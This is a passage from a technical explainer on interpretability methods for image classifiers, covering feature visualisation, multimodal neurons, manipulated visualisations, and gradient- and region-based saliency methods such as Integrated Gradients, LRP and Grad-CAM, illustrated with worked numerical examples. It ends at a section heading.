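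Polysemantic units make a network much harder to explain. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Setting unit 55 to zero would presumably affect the scores for both cats and cars, so even ablation would not identify a single role for it.

### Checking the pictures against the weights

Generated images and photographs only show how a unit responds to particular inputs. In the Circuits project of 2020 and 2021, Olah and colleagues also examined how the weights produce the response. Their main example is a family of units they call curve detectors, in an early layer of Inception.

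The optimised image for each of these units shows curves at a different orientation. Photographs that strongly excite a unit contain curves at the same orientation as its optimised image. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the unit gradually stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation responded instead. The units also responded as expected to drawings of curves, but did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

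The weights provide another kind of evidence. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve units in an earlier layer, with a 5x5 grid of weights for each unit. If a simpler unit has the same orientation as the detector, the positive weights in its grid lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The detector therefore adds up short pieces of curve along the path of a longer curve. Suppose five pieces each give a response of 2. If they lie on the curve, where the weights are 1, the total is 10. If they lie beside it, where the weights are -0.2, the total is -2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The researchers also set all the weights by hand according to this description, and the handmade units behaved much like the trained ones.

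The weights are stronger evidence than any single picture because they apply to every image. But Olah and colleagues don't rule out that the unit occasionally responds to something else, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The approach is also slow. They write that they are confident that meaningful units exist because they spent thousands of hours studying units one by one.

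The weights also suggested where polysemantic units come from. One Inception unit detects cars by combining units for windows at the top of the area it covers with units for wheels at the bottom. The network then spreads this result over several units in the next layer that mainly respond to dogs, rather than passing it on through another car unit as one would expect.

Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network use fewer units. For example, one unit might respond to terriers and cars, and another to hounds and cars. If both respond, the image shows a car, and if only one responds, it shows that unit's kind of dog, so two units can distinguish three things. This fails when a terrier and a hound appear together, but that may be rare enough not to matter. The explanation fits the weights they found, although they offered it as an interpretation of a few examples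 rather than a measured result.

### Units that respond to a thing and its name

CLIP, a network that OpenAI announced in early 2021, learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied its image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, using optimised images, top-activating images and pictures of written words.

One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) compares it with a unit in Inception that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The paper calls such CLIP units multimodal, after the neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to both a person's picture and their written name. Fortune (2021) reported that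 the optimised image for a CLIP unit associated with gold contained shiny, coin-like objects and the word "gold". Like a polysemantic unit, a multimodal unit has several very different triggers, but the triggers of a multimodal unit share a subject.

Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer by hand. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and could not yet interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the share of interpretable units in the whole layer could be between 64% and 88%.

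They examined a unit for Donald Trump more closely by labelling about 650 images that excited it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images with responses more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The unit also responded, less strongly, to his vice-president Mike Pence. Labelling images across the whole range is a clear improvement on looking only at the top few, but it does not show what share of all Trump pictures the unit would detect.

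Text in an image can also change how CLIP classifies it. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI connects such errors to particular units. One unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This suggests that the unit's response affects the output, which a picture of what excites the unit most could not show. But the added text also changes the responses of many other units, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this one.

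Some concepts have no unit of their own. CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit and suspect that a combination of units carries the information. A network can also develop multimodal units without learning from pictures and captions together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports them in a language model trained only on text, after researchers connected it to a separately trained image network through a single linear layer.

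### Can the images be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough criticism of optimised images in *Don't trust your eyes*. They showed that someone can manipulate these images without noticeably changing how a network classifies photographs.

Their "fooling circuit" relies on the fact that the images in an optimisation search look different from photographs. A small classifier inside the network tells the two apart with an accuracy of 99.49%. Call its output *E*, with 0 for a photograph and 1 for a generated image. The manipulated unit *A* adds the results of two gates, which in simplified form are

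*A* = ReLU(*F* - 1000*E*) + ReLU(*D* - 1000(1 - *E*))

The manipulated unit's response, *A*, equals its original response, *F*, for a photograph, and the response of any unit the manipulator chooses, *D*, for a generated image. If *F* is 7 and *D* is 40, *A* is 7 for a photograph and 40 for a generated image. Searching for an image that maximises *A* therefore produces the picture for *D*, which in one demonstration was the Mona Lisa. In another, the researchers gave every class in Inception the picture of a different class, and Inception's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

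A second method, which needs no classifier, adds filters that stay at zero until a unit's response exceeds the range seen in photographs. This works because generated images usually excite units far more than any photograph does. With the filters added, all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 had nearly the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These results matter to an auditor who receives a network from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour. They are less informative about a network that nobody has tampered with. An auditor also has other evidence. Since *A* responds to photographs just as *F* does, its top-activating photographs would not match the Mona Lisa, and the extra gates would be visible in the weights to anyone who looked for them.

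Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified Inception network. If the network processes an optimised image of a crocodile as it does a photograph of one, both should excite roughly the same units on the way to the class score. The researchers compared the activations in each layer using a rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes. The result was near 0 over the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimised crocodile was about as similar to photographs of crocodiles as to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

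This shows that much of the network processes generated images differently from natural ones, even when both reach the same class score. How much this weakens the method seems less certain. The early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and optimised images have unusual colours and textures. A pencil drawing of a crocodile might also score low in those layers, but few people would call it misleading.

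In ResNet-50, 156 units, or 0.69%, do not respond to any image in the ImageNet training set, yet their optimised images look just like those of other units. An optimised image therefore can't show whether a unit does anything when the network classifies photographs. Much of the work in this section relied on Inception, where the comparable units all responded to at least one training image.

The theoretical part of the paper is about what a person can conclude from a perfect optimised image. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest response, 10, and its lowest, 0, and we want to predict its response to a new photograph. If we always guess 5, we are never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

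The reason is that very different units can have the same two images. One unit might respond with 10 to every cat, and another with 10 to one particular cat picture and 0 to all other cats. For those other cats, any prediction that is good for one unit is bad for the other. In general, the two images don't even show whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. An exact prediction is guaranteed only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number, which are nothing like a unit in an image classifier.

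The proof is correct as a statement about guarantees, but its standard is very strict. It uses the largest error over all possible images, including random noise, so a prediction that is right for every photograph but wrong for one image of noise still fails. Experiments are needed to show how well people predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs, and a later section describes them. Geirhos and colleagues write that their findings don't make the technique a "dead end". They also found that people interpreted units somewhat more easily if the first steps of the search ran in a straighter line (the absolute correlation was 0.36). They call this very preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand, and suggest building networks with such units.

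For an ordinary network, the best reply to these objections is probably to treat an optimised image as one piece of evidence, as Olah and colleagues do. The image shows that certain features make the unit respond, and photographs then show whether it responds to the same features in normal use.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to make the images more natural with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a search that adjusts a text prompt instead of pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, turns the prompt into a picture, and the classifier processes it. The gradient then runs back through both networks to update the prompt, while the networks themselves stay unchanged.

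*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises this approach, arguing that a prompt cannot carry all the information in an image, and reports that the loss is especially harmful for units inside a network. It also objects that hand-designed penalties introduce outside biases. It proposes an alternative, EnergyDPS, which is meant to avoid both problems, and describes the result as lossless.

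Making generated images look more natural would probably make the fooling circuit harder to build, because the circuit depends on distinguishing them from photographs. It would not affect the theoretical result, because even a perfectly realistic image that maximally activates a unit does not show how the unit responds to other images. Using a diffusion model also raises the earlier concern about learned generators, because the model adds a great deal of detail of its own.

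Other researchers have extended the technique to new kinds of network. Zhu and Cangelosi apply the same procedure to convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside a diffusion model. The search changes the compressed code from which the model produces its picture, and it starts from an image that the researchers have already steered towards the feature. Starting from this image makes a recognisable result more likely, but some of the final picture may come from the starting image.

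## Saliency maps from gradients

Activation maximisation repeatedly changes an image along the gradient of a class score. A saliency map displays this gradient, computed once for a real photograph. It takes a single backward pass and no extra training. Simonyan and colleagues made such maps for an ImageNet classifier in the same 2013 paper as their generated pictures of classes. The maps look noisy, and a pixel can have a gradient of zero even though it helped produce the score. Most later methods try to fix these two weaknesses.

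### The basic map

If a classifier were linear, its score for "cat" would be the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by a fixed weight, plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight would then show how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph *I₀* a linear function approximates it:

*S(I)* ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* is the gradient of *S* at *I₀*

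Each pixel has three gradients, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three, so a pixel with gradients of 0.2, -0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7 in the map. They do this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and average the results.

The pooled value of 23 from the first section had a gradient of -1 for three pixels on the left, +1 for three on the right and 0 elsewhere. The map uses only absolute values, so it consists of two equally bright vertical lines and doesn't show that brightening the three left pixels would lower the output.

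Simonyan and colleagues describe the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. Someone building an adversarial example needs this information, but the pixels that produced the score can be quite different.

### Finding objects with the map

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps show where an object is by entering the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition, in which entrants had to draw a box around the object. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. They then used a standard program called GraphCut to divide the picture by colour into foreground and background, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable labels.

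Simonyan and colleagues' top-5 error was 46.4%. The winner, which had learned from boxes drawn by people, reached 29.9%. The group's entry from the year before had also learned from boxes but used older techniques, and its error was 50.0%. A wrong label counts as an error in this task, and their network's five guesses missed the correct label for 17.7% of the validation images. If the same network supplied the labels, roughly 29 of the 46.4 percentage points came from inaccurate boxes.

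The gradients of a network trained only on image labels concentrate around the object often enough to help locate it, which was new at the time. The result is weaker evidence about the maps themselves, because colour segmentation also helped produce the boxes. Simonyan and colleagues added this step because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a cat's face. They report no comparison with a fixed box in the middle of every picture, where photographers tend to place objects. A good box also doesn't show that a map is faithful to what the network uses. If the network had recognised cats by the sofa cushions near them, a faithful map would have done worse in the competition.

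### Three ways back through a ReLU

Two other methods produce cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass at each ReLU. The older one, the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs a classifier's layers in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out what activates a unit. They kept one response in a layer, set the others to zero, and passed the result back to the pixels by repeating three steps.

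The first step undoes the pooling, using the position of each maximum recorded during the forward pass. The pooled 23 came from the top right corner of its window, so it goes back there and the other three positions get zero. The second step is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The third applies the layer's filters again, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The nine image patches that most activated one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet's pictures showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to debug AlexNet. They saw artefacts in the second layer and traced them to the first layer's filters, which moved four pixels at a time. Using smaller filters that moved two pixels at a time removed the artefacts and made the network more accurate.

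Simonyan and colleagues worked out that the deconvnet does the same arithmetic as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined the two rules into a third, guided backpropagation. Suppose three units received inputs of 2, -1 and 3 in the forward pass, and the signal that comes back to them from the layer above is -1, 4 and 5:

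```
forward input        2   -1    3
backward signal     -1    4    5

plain gradient      -1    0    5   keeps the signal if the input was positive
deconvnet            0    4    5   keeps the signal if the signal is positive
guided               0    0    5   keeps the signal if both are positive
```

When a ReLU unit is active and lowers the class score, the plain gradient keeps this negative evidence, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard it. If a unit is inactive, a small change to its input has no effect on the score, but the deconvnet still passes back any positive signal that reaches the unit from the layer above.

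Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule, guided backpropagation, because their network had no pooling layers. A deconvnet's pictures depend on the particular photograph only through the positions of the maxima recorded during pooling. Without those positions, it produced no recognisable pictures for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation instead uses the record of which ReLUs were active, and it produced much sharper pictures.

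The price of this sharpness is easiest to see in a tiny network from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

*output* = ReLU(ReLU(*x₁*) - 1 - ReLU(*x₂*))

Let *x₁* stand for pointed ears and *x₂* for a dog collar, with values of 3 and 1. The output is 1, and without the collar it would be 2. The signal that reaches the collar's ReLU in the backward pass is -1, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both set it to zero. They give the collar a value of zero for any input, so a person looking at the neat outline of an ear in such a map would have no reason to suspect that the collar halved the score.

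### Averaging away the noise

Plain gradient maps are speckled with bright pixels that seem unrelated to the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the speckles appear because the gradient fluctuates too quickly to mean much at any single point, rather than because the network depends on those scattered pixels. They moved in tiny steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network labelled every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a given pixel changed considerably. A network with ReLUs computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at creases, where the gradient changes abruptly, and even a small step may cross several creases.

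Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph *n* times and averages the gradients:

*SmoothGrad* = (1/*n*) x *sum of the gradients at the n noisy copies*

Suppose that in five noisy copies of an image, a pixel on the cat's ear has gradients of 3, 1, 2, 4 and 0, while a pixel on the wall has 3, -4, 2, -2 and 1. Both pixels are equally bright in a map of the first copy. Their average gradients are 2 and 0, so only the ear pixel is visible in the averaged map. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found that using more than 50 copies made little difference to the map. Averaging also works for guided backpropagation and other gradient-based methods.

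Researchers judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also checked whether the map changed when it was computed for a different object in the same picture. This seems more relevant to faithfulness, because a map that stays the same for "monkey" and "spoon" can hardly explain the classifier's score for either.

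Smilkov and colleagues also found that a map's appearance depends heavily on how its values are converted to colours. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and unless these values are capped, for example at the 99th percentile, nearly the whole map is black. Whether to show the sign of the gradient depends on the data. Handwritten digits in the standard collection are always white, so a positive gradient means evidence for the digit. In photographs, a ball may be lighter or darker than its surroundings, which reverses the sign, and absolute values gave clearer maps for such images.

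*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad introduces noise of its own, because some noisy copies contain pixel values that no image can have. If a pixel has a brightness of 250 out of 255 and the noise has a standard deviation of 38, the pixel exceeds the maximum in almost half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* puts the share of such noise in SmoothGrad's maps at up to 12.6%.

### When the gradient is zero

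Averaging over a small neighbourhood does not help if the score is flat throughout it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the simplest example, a network with one input:

*f(x)* = 1 - ReLU(1 - *x*)

If a model's output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0. A saliency map would then show that the input does not matter, although the output would be 0 without it. This is called saturation. It may well be common in image classifiers, since more evidence of a cat adds little to the output when the image already clearly shows one.

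*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a version with two inputs, 1 - ReLU(1 - *a* - *b*). If *a* and *b* stand for a cat's two ears and both are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are 0. Removing one ear leaves the output at 1, so covering one part of the image at a time also fails to show that the ears matter.

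Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, looks at the whole way from a baseline to the photograph. The baseline *x'* is an image that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. Between the two lies a series of images that start out black and gradually brighten into the photograph *x*. A small step along this series, covering a fraction *dα* of the way, changes pixel *i* by (*xᵢ* - *x'ᵢ*)*dα*. This changes the output by about the same amount multiplied by the pixel's gradient at that point. Adding up the contributions of all pixels over all steps gives the total change in the output. Adding up only those of pixel *i* gives its value in the map:

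*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* - *x'ᵢ*) x *the average gradient for pixel i along the way from x' to x*

In the example with one input, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. In the example with two ears, each ear gets an attribution of 0.5.

In practice, a computer averages over a limited number of images. In the example, five evenly spaced steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, give 2 x 0.4 = 0.8, and 101 steps give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is not close to that total.

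They also used the method to find a fault in a network for predicting the effects of molecules. Several atoms in a molecule received identical values although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers then looked at the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. This is good evidence for the method, because they could confirm the fault independently of the map.

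### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues did not try to prove with experiments that their maps are right. If deleting the brightest pixels lowers the score, the network may simply have never seen an image with holes in it, and if the map looks wrong, the network itself may be at fault. They therefore set out properties that any such method should have:

- Completeness: the values of all pixels add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline.
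- Sensitivity: if the photograph and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a value other than zero. A pixel on which the network does not depend at all gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same map, however differently they compute it.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.
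- Symmetry: two pixels that play interchangeable roles and have the same values get the same value in the map.

The plain gradient violates completeness and sensitivity, as the saturated network shows. Integrated Gradients has all five properties, and the paper argued that it is the only method of its kind that does. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples. They give four different sets of axioms and prove that, for each set, Integrated Gradients is the only method in a class of methods that satisfies it. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition called symmetric monotonicity.

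Even a correct uniqueness proof only helps someone who accepts the axioms, and reasonable people may disagree about them. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. An older method from economics switches on the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the output. Whichever input comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

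### The baseline problem

The axioms also leave the baseline open. Suppose a photograph consists of two pixels, one for a black cat with value 0 and one for a white wall with value 1. The network's score is the wall's value minus the cat's, so it responds to dark animals against bright backgrounds and gives this photograph a score of 1. Integrated Gradients produces the following maps:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Cat | Wall |
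|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three maps satisfy every axiom. With a black baseline, the cat does not appear because it does not differ from the baseline, so a user would conclude that the network relies on the wall. With a white baseline, the user would conclude that the network relies on the cat.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, and all three images qualify. They note that random noise would also work, but that black may give cleaner edges. They rightly reject baselines such as an adversarially altered photograph of a microscope, which might score zero for "elephant", because the map would then partly describe the alteration. Their criteria exclude some bad baselines but don't determine which of the remaining ones to use.

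Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits on black, this is obviously a black image. For DNA sequences, they shuffled each sequence several times and averaged the results. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the same idea for Integrated Gradients, called ExpectedGradient. Averaging over black and white baselines would give the cat and the wall 0.5 each, which seems the most sensible result for this network. But the user still has to choose which baselines to average, and no choice is obvious for photographs.

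### Faster rules

Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds of backward passes. Several other methods that also aim to divide the score among the pixels need only one.

The simplest alternative to the plain gradient is gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Someone puts $100,000 into one that returns 1.05 times the money and $1,000 into one that returns 10 times, and ends up with $115,000. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where the next dollar would earn more. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, the amount each investment contributed to the total.

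For a nonlinear network, the product of gradient and input estimates how the score would change if the pixel went to zero. The method therefore implicitly compares the image with a black one, and black pixels always get a value of zero, so the map cannot highlight a black cat. It also fails for the saturated network, where an input of 2 times a gradient of 0 gives 0. The maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since each gradient is multiplied by a pixel value.

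Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and hands it down from layer to layer, so that the total stays the same. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount that each unit receives its relevance. In the basic rule, a unit passes its relevance on to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

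*relevance passed to input i* = *unit's relevance* x (*contribution of i*) / (*sum of all contributions*)

where a contribution is the input's activation times its weight. Suppose a cat score of 6 is the sum of 8 from a unit for ears and -2 from a unit for snouts. These are the two units' relevances. The ear unit's own activation was 4, to which one pixel contributed 3 and another 1, so the two pixels receive 8 x 3/4 = 6 and 8 x 1/4 = 2. The snout unit depends on a single pixel, which receives -2. The pixels' relevances add up to 6 again.

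Bach and colleagues stress that keeping the total constant does not guarantee a sensible map. A rule could keep the total constant by giving every pixel a share with the same sign as the score, but then no pixel could count as evidence against the label. The basic rule divides each contribution by the sum of the contributions, so it produces very large values when they nearly cancel. Contributions of 100 and -99 sum to 1, so the inputs receive 100 times and -99 times the unit's relevance. The usual remedy is to add a small number, ε, to the absolute value of the denominator. Users often apply different rules to different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the rule with ε for the fully connected layer and another for the convolutional layers.

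DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image, which serves as the baseline. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the saturated network with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to -1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, while the gradient is 0. The two minus signs in the formula for *f* cancel, so the result is 2 x 0.5 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, but DeepLIFT needs only one pass.

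DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution scores. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(*x* - 10) outputs 0.01 at *x* = 10.01. DeepLIFT gives *x* a score of 0.01 there, while gradient times input gives it 10.01, up from 0 just below the threshold.

However, DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. The network with the ears and the collar always has the same output as ReLU(ReLU(*x₁* - 1) - ReLU(*x₂*)). For the inputs 3 and 1 and a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives the ears and the collar 1.5 and -0.5 in the first network, but 2 and -1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and -0.5 in both. This difference matters if an explanation is meant to describe how a network responds to its inputs. Someone who wants to know how the network computes its output internally might accept different maps for different computations.

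### When the methods agree

In *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier account of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues prove that LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input in a network with only ReLUs, if the calculation includes the constants that units add to their sums. In the example above, the first ear pixel contributed 3 to a unit whose weight in the cat score is 8/4 = 2, and 3 x 2 is the 6 that it received. Two methods with different justifications can therefore produce identical maps, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

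Ancona and colleagues add that LRP with the same rule also equals DeepLIFT with a black reference if the units add no constants and turn an input of zero into zero. In a ReLU network without constants, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline joins them. Doubling every pixel value then doubles every number in the network, so the gradient stays the same all the way from black to the photograph. Real networks do have such constants, and the methods then differ. For the saturated network, whose input of 2 raised the output by 1, they give:

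| Method | Backward passes | Value for the input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad with little noise | about 50 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, reference 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 20 to 300 | 1 |

A method that gives each pixel a single number cannot always account for the effect of removing groups of pixels. Ancona and colleagues ask that the values of any group of pixels add up to the drop in the score when those pixels are set to zero. They prove that the methods they compare can meet this condition for groups of every size only if the network behaves like a linear one. For example, if removing either of an animal's ears from an image leaves the score unchanged but removing both lowers it by 1, the values for each ear should add up to 0 and the values for both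 ears together should add up to 1, which is impossible.

They also measured how well each method's values predict changes in the score. For each of about a thousand images per collection, they set random groups of pixels to zero and correlated the drop in the score with the sum of the values the method had given those pixels. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave very similar results on most networks. On Inception V3, a later version of Inception, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. This is a significant weakness, because Inception V3 was the most realistic image classifier in the comparison.

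### Use on vision transformers

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only gradients from a network, so they apply to vision transformers unchanged. Guided backpropagation is harder to apply because it is a rule for ReLUs, which many transformers replace with smoother functions.

LRP and DeepLIFT need a rule for every operation in the network, and multiplication causes problems in transformers, which compare patches by multiplying numbers that both depend on the image. If two inputs are both 2 and the baseline is 0, their product is 4, but gradient times input gives each input 2 x 2 = 4, for a total of 8. Ancona and colleagues found the same kind of error in DeepLIFT on language networks that multiply activations. Integrated Gradients gives each input 2. The 2016 paper on DeepLIFT already had a rule for products that would do the same, but somebody has to write such a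 rule for each new kind of layer.

For this reason, the variants used on vision transformers in 2025 and 2026 are probably mostly Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and forms of LRP that have their own rules for these multiplications. The choice of baseline is as unsettled for transformers as for convolutional networks.

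## Saliency maps from regions and from covering parts of the image

Gradient maps give a value to every pixel, but a single pixel reveals little about the object in an image. Other saliency maps work with regions. Class activation mapping and its successor, Grad-CAM, build a heat map from the activation maps of a late layer. Another group of methods covers parts of the image and records how the class score changes, which is closer to an experiment. The main difficulty with these methods is that an image with a grey square on it is unlike the training images.

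### Class activation mapping

Each activation map in the last convolutional layer shows where in the photograph a unit responded. Combining these maps into a single map for "cat" requires knowing how much each unit counts towards the cat score. To obtain these weights, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced the fully connected layers at the end of the network with global average pooling, which reduces each activation map to its average. A single final layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages.

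Take a layer with two units, whose weights for "cat" are 0.5 and -1:

```
unit 1, weight 0.5     unit 2, weight -1     weighted sum
4  0                   0  0                  2   0
0  0                   0  2                  0  -2
```

The weighted sum on the right, stretched to the size of the photograph, is the class activation map. The sum's four entries average 0, which is also the cat score, because averaging the maps before or after weighting them gives the same result. The map therefore divides the score exactly among the positions of the last convolutional layer, but not among pixels, since each position depends on a wide area of the photograph.

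The calculation requires each unit to have a single weight for each class. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for every position of every map, and its outputs pass through further ReLUs before reaching the class score, so no single number describes a unit's contribution. ResNet already ends in global average pooling, so it needs no change.

The other networks had to be trained further after the change, and most lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. AlexNet lost the most, with its top-5 error rising from 19.5% to 26.3%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced the error to 20.9%.

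Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the bright part of each map and measured how well the boxes located objects in ImageNet images. On the validation images, their modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 43.0%, against 50.6% for gradient maps from the original GoogLeNet. With a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, the error on the test images was 37.1%. The researchers stress that this is close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on boxes drawn by people. A GoogLeNet trained on such boxes is a fairer comparison, and its error was 26.7%.

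### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special last layer by computing the weights from gradients. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every entry of every activation map in a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Average the gradients over each map. The average is that unit's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the maps, and set negative values to zero.
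4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

In the example above, suppose the gradients for the first map are 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5, and those for the second are all -1. The weighted sum is again (2, 0; 0, -2), with the rows separated by a semicolon, and the third step turns it into (2, 0; 0, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well when negative values were kept. But the resulting map shows the evidence for a cat at the top left and omits the equally strong evidence against it. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a second map, (0, 0; 0, 2), which marks the regions whose removal should raise the cat score.

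Averaging the gradients also loses information. The first unit responds only at the top left, where its gradient is 0.2. Multiplying its response by that gradient gives 0.8, but Grad-CAM gives 2 because its average includes gradients from positions where the unit did not respond. In a network that ends with global average pooling, each unit's gradient is the same at every position. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as class activation mapping, except that it is scaled by a constant and has no negative values.

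A Grad-CAM map is coarse because it has only as many entries as the activation maps it is built from. For VGG-16 that is 14 by 14, so each entry covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image. Enlarging the map interpolates between entries, which produces smooth blobs but adds no information. An earlier layer would give a finer map, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers of a ResNet were much worse at telling classes apart. They also multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, which restores fine detail such as a cat's stripes.

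On unmodified VGG-16, boxes from Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4%, close to the 45.1% for class activation mapping on a modified version of the network. To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting changes in the score with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. That may be true, but a correlation of 0.254 is still weak.

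The Grad-CAM researchers also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave the label "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the two animals, even though the network now gave both labels a probability of practically zero. The researchers count this as robustness, but a map that correctly locates the cat doesn't show the user that the classifier has stopped recognising it.

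### Sliding a square over the photograph

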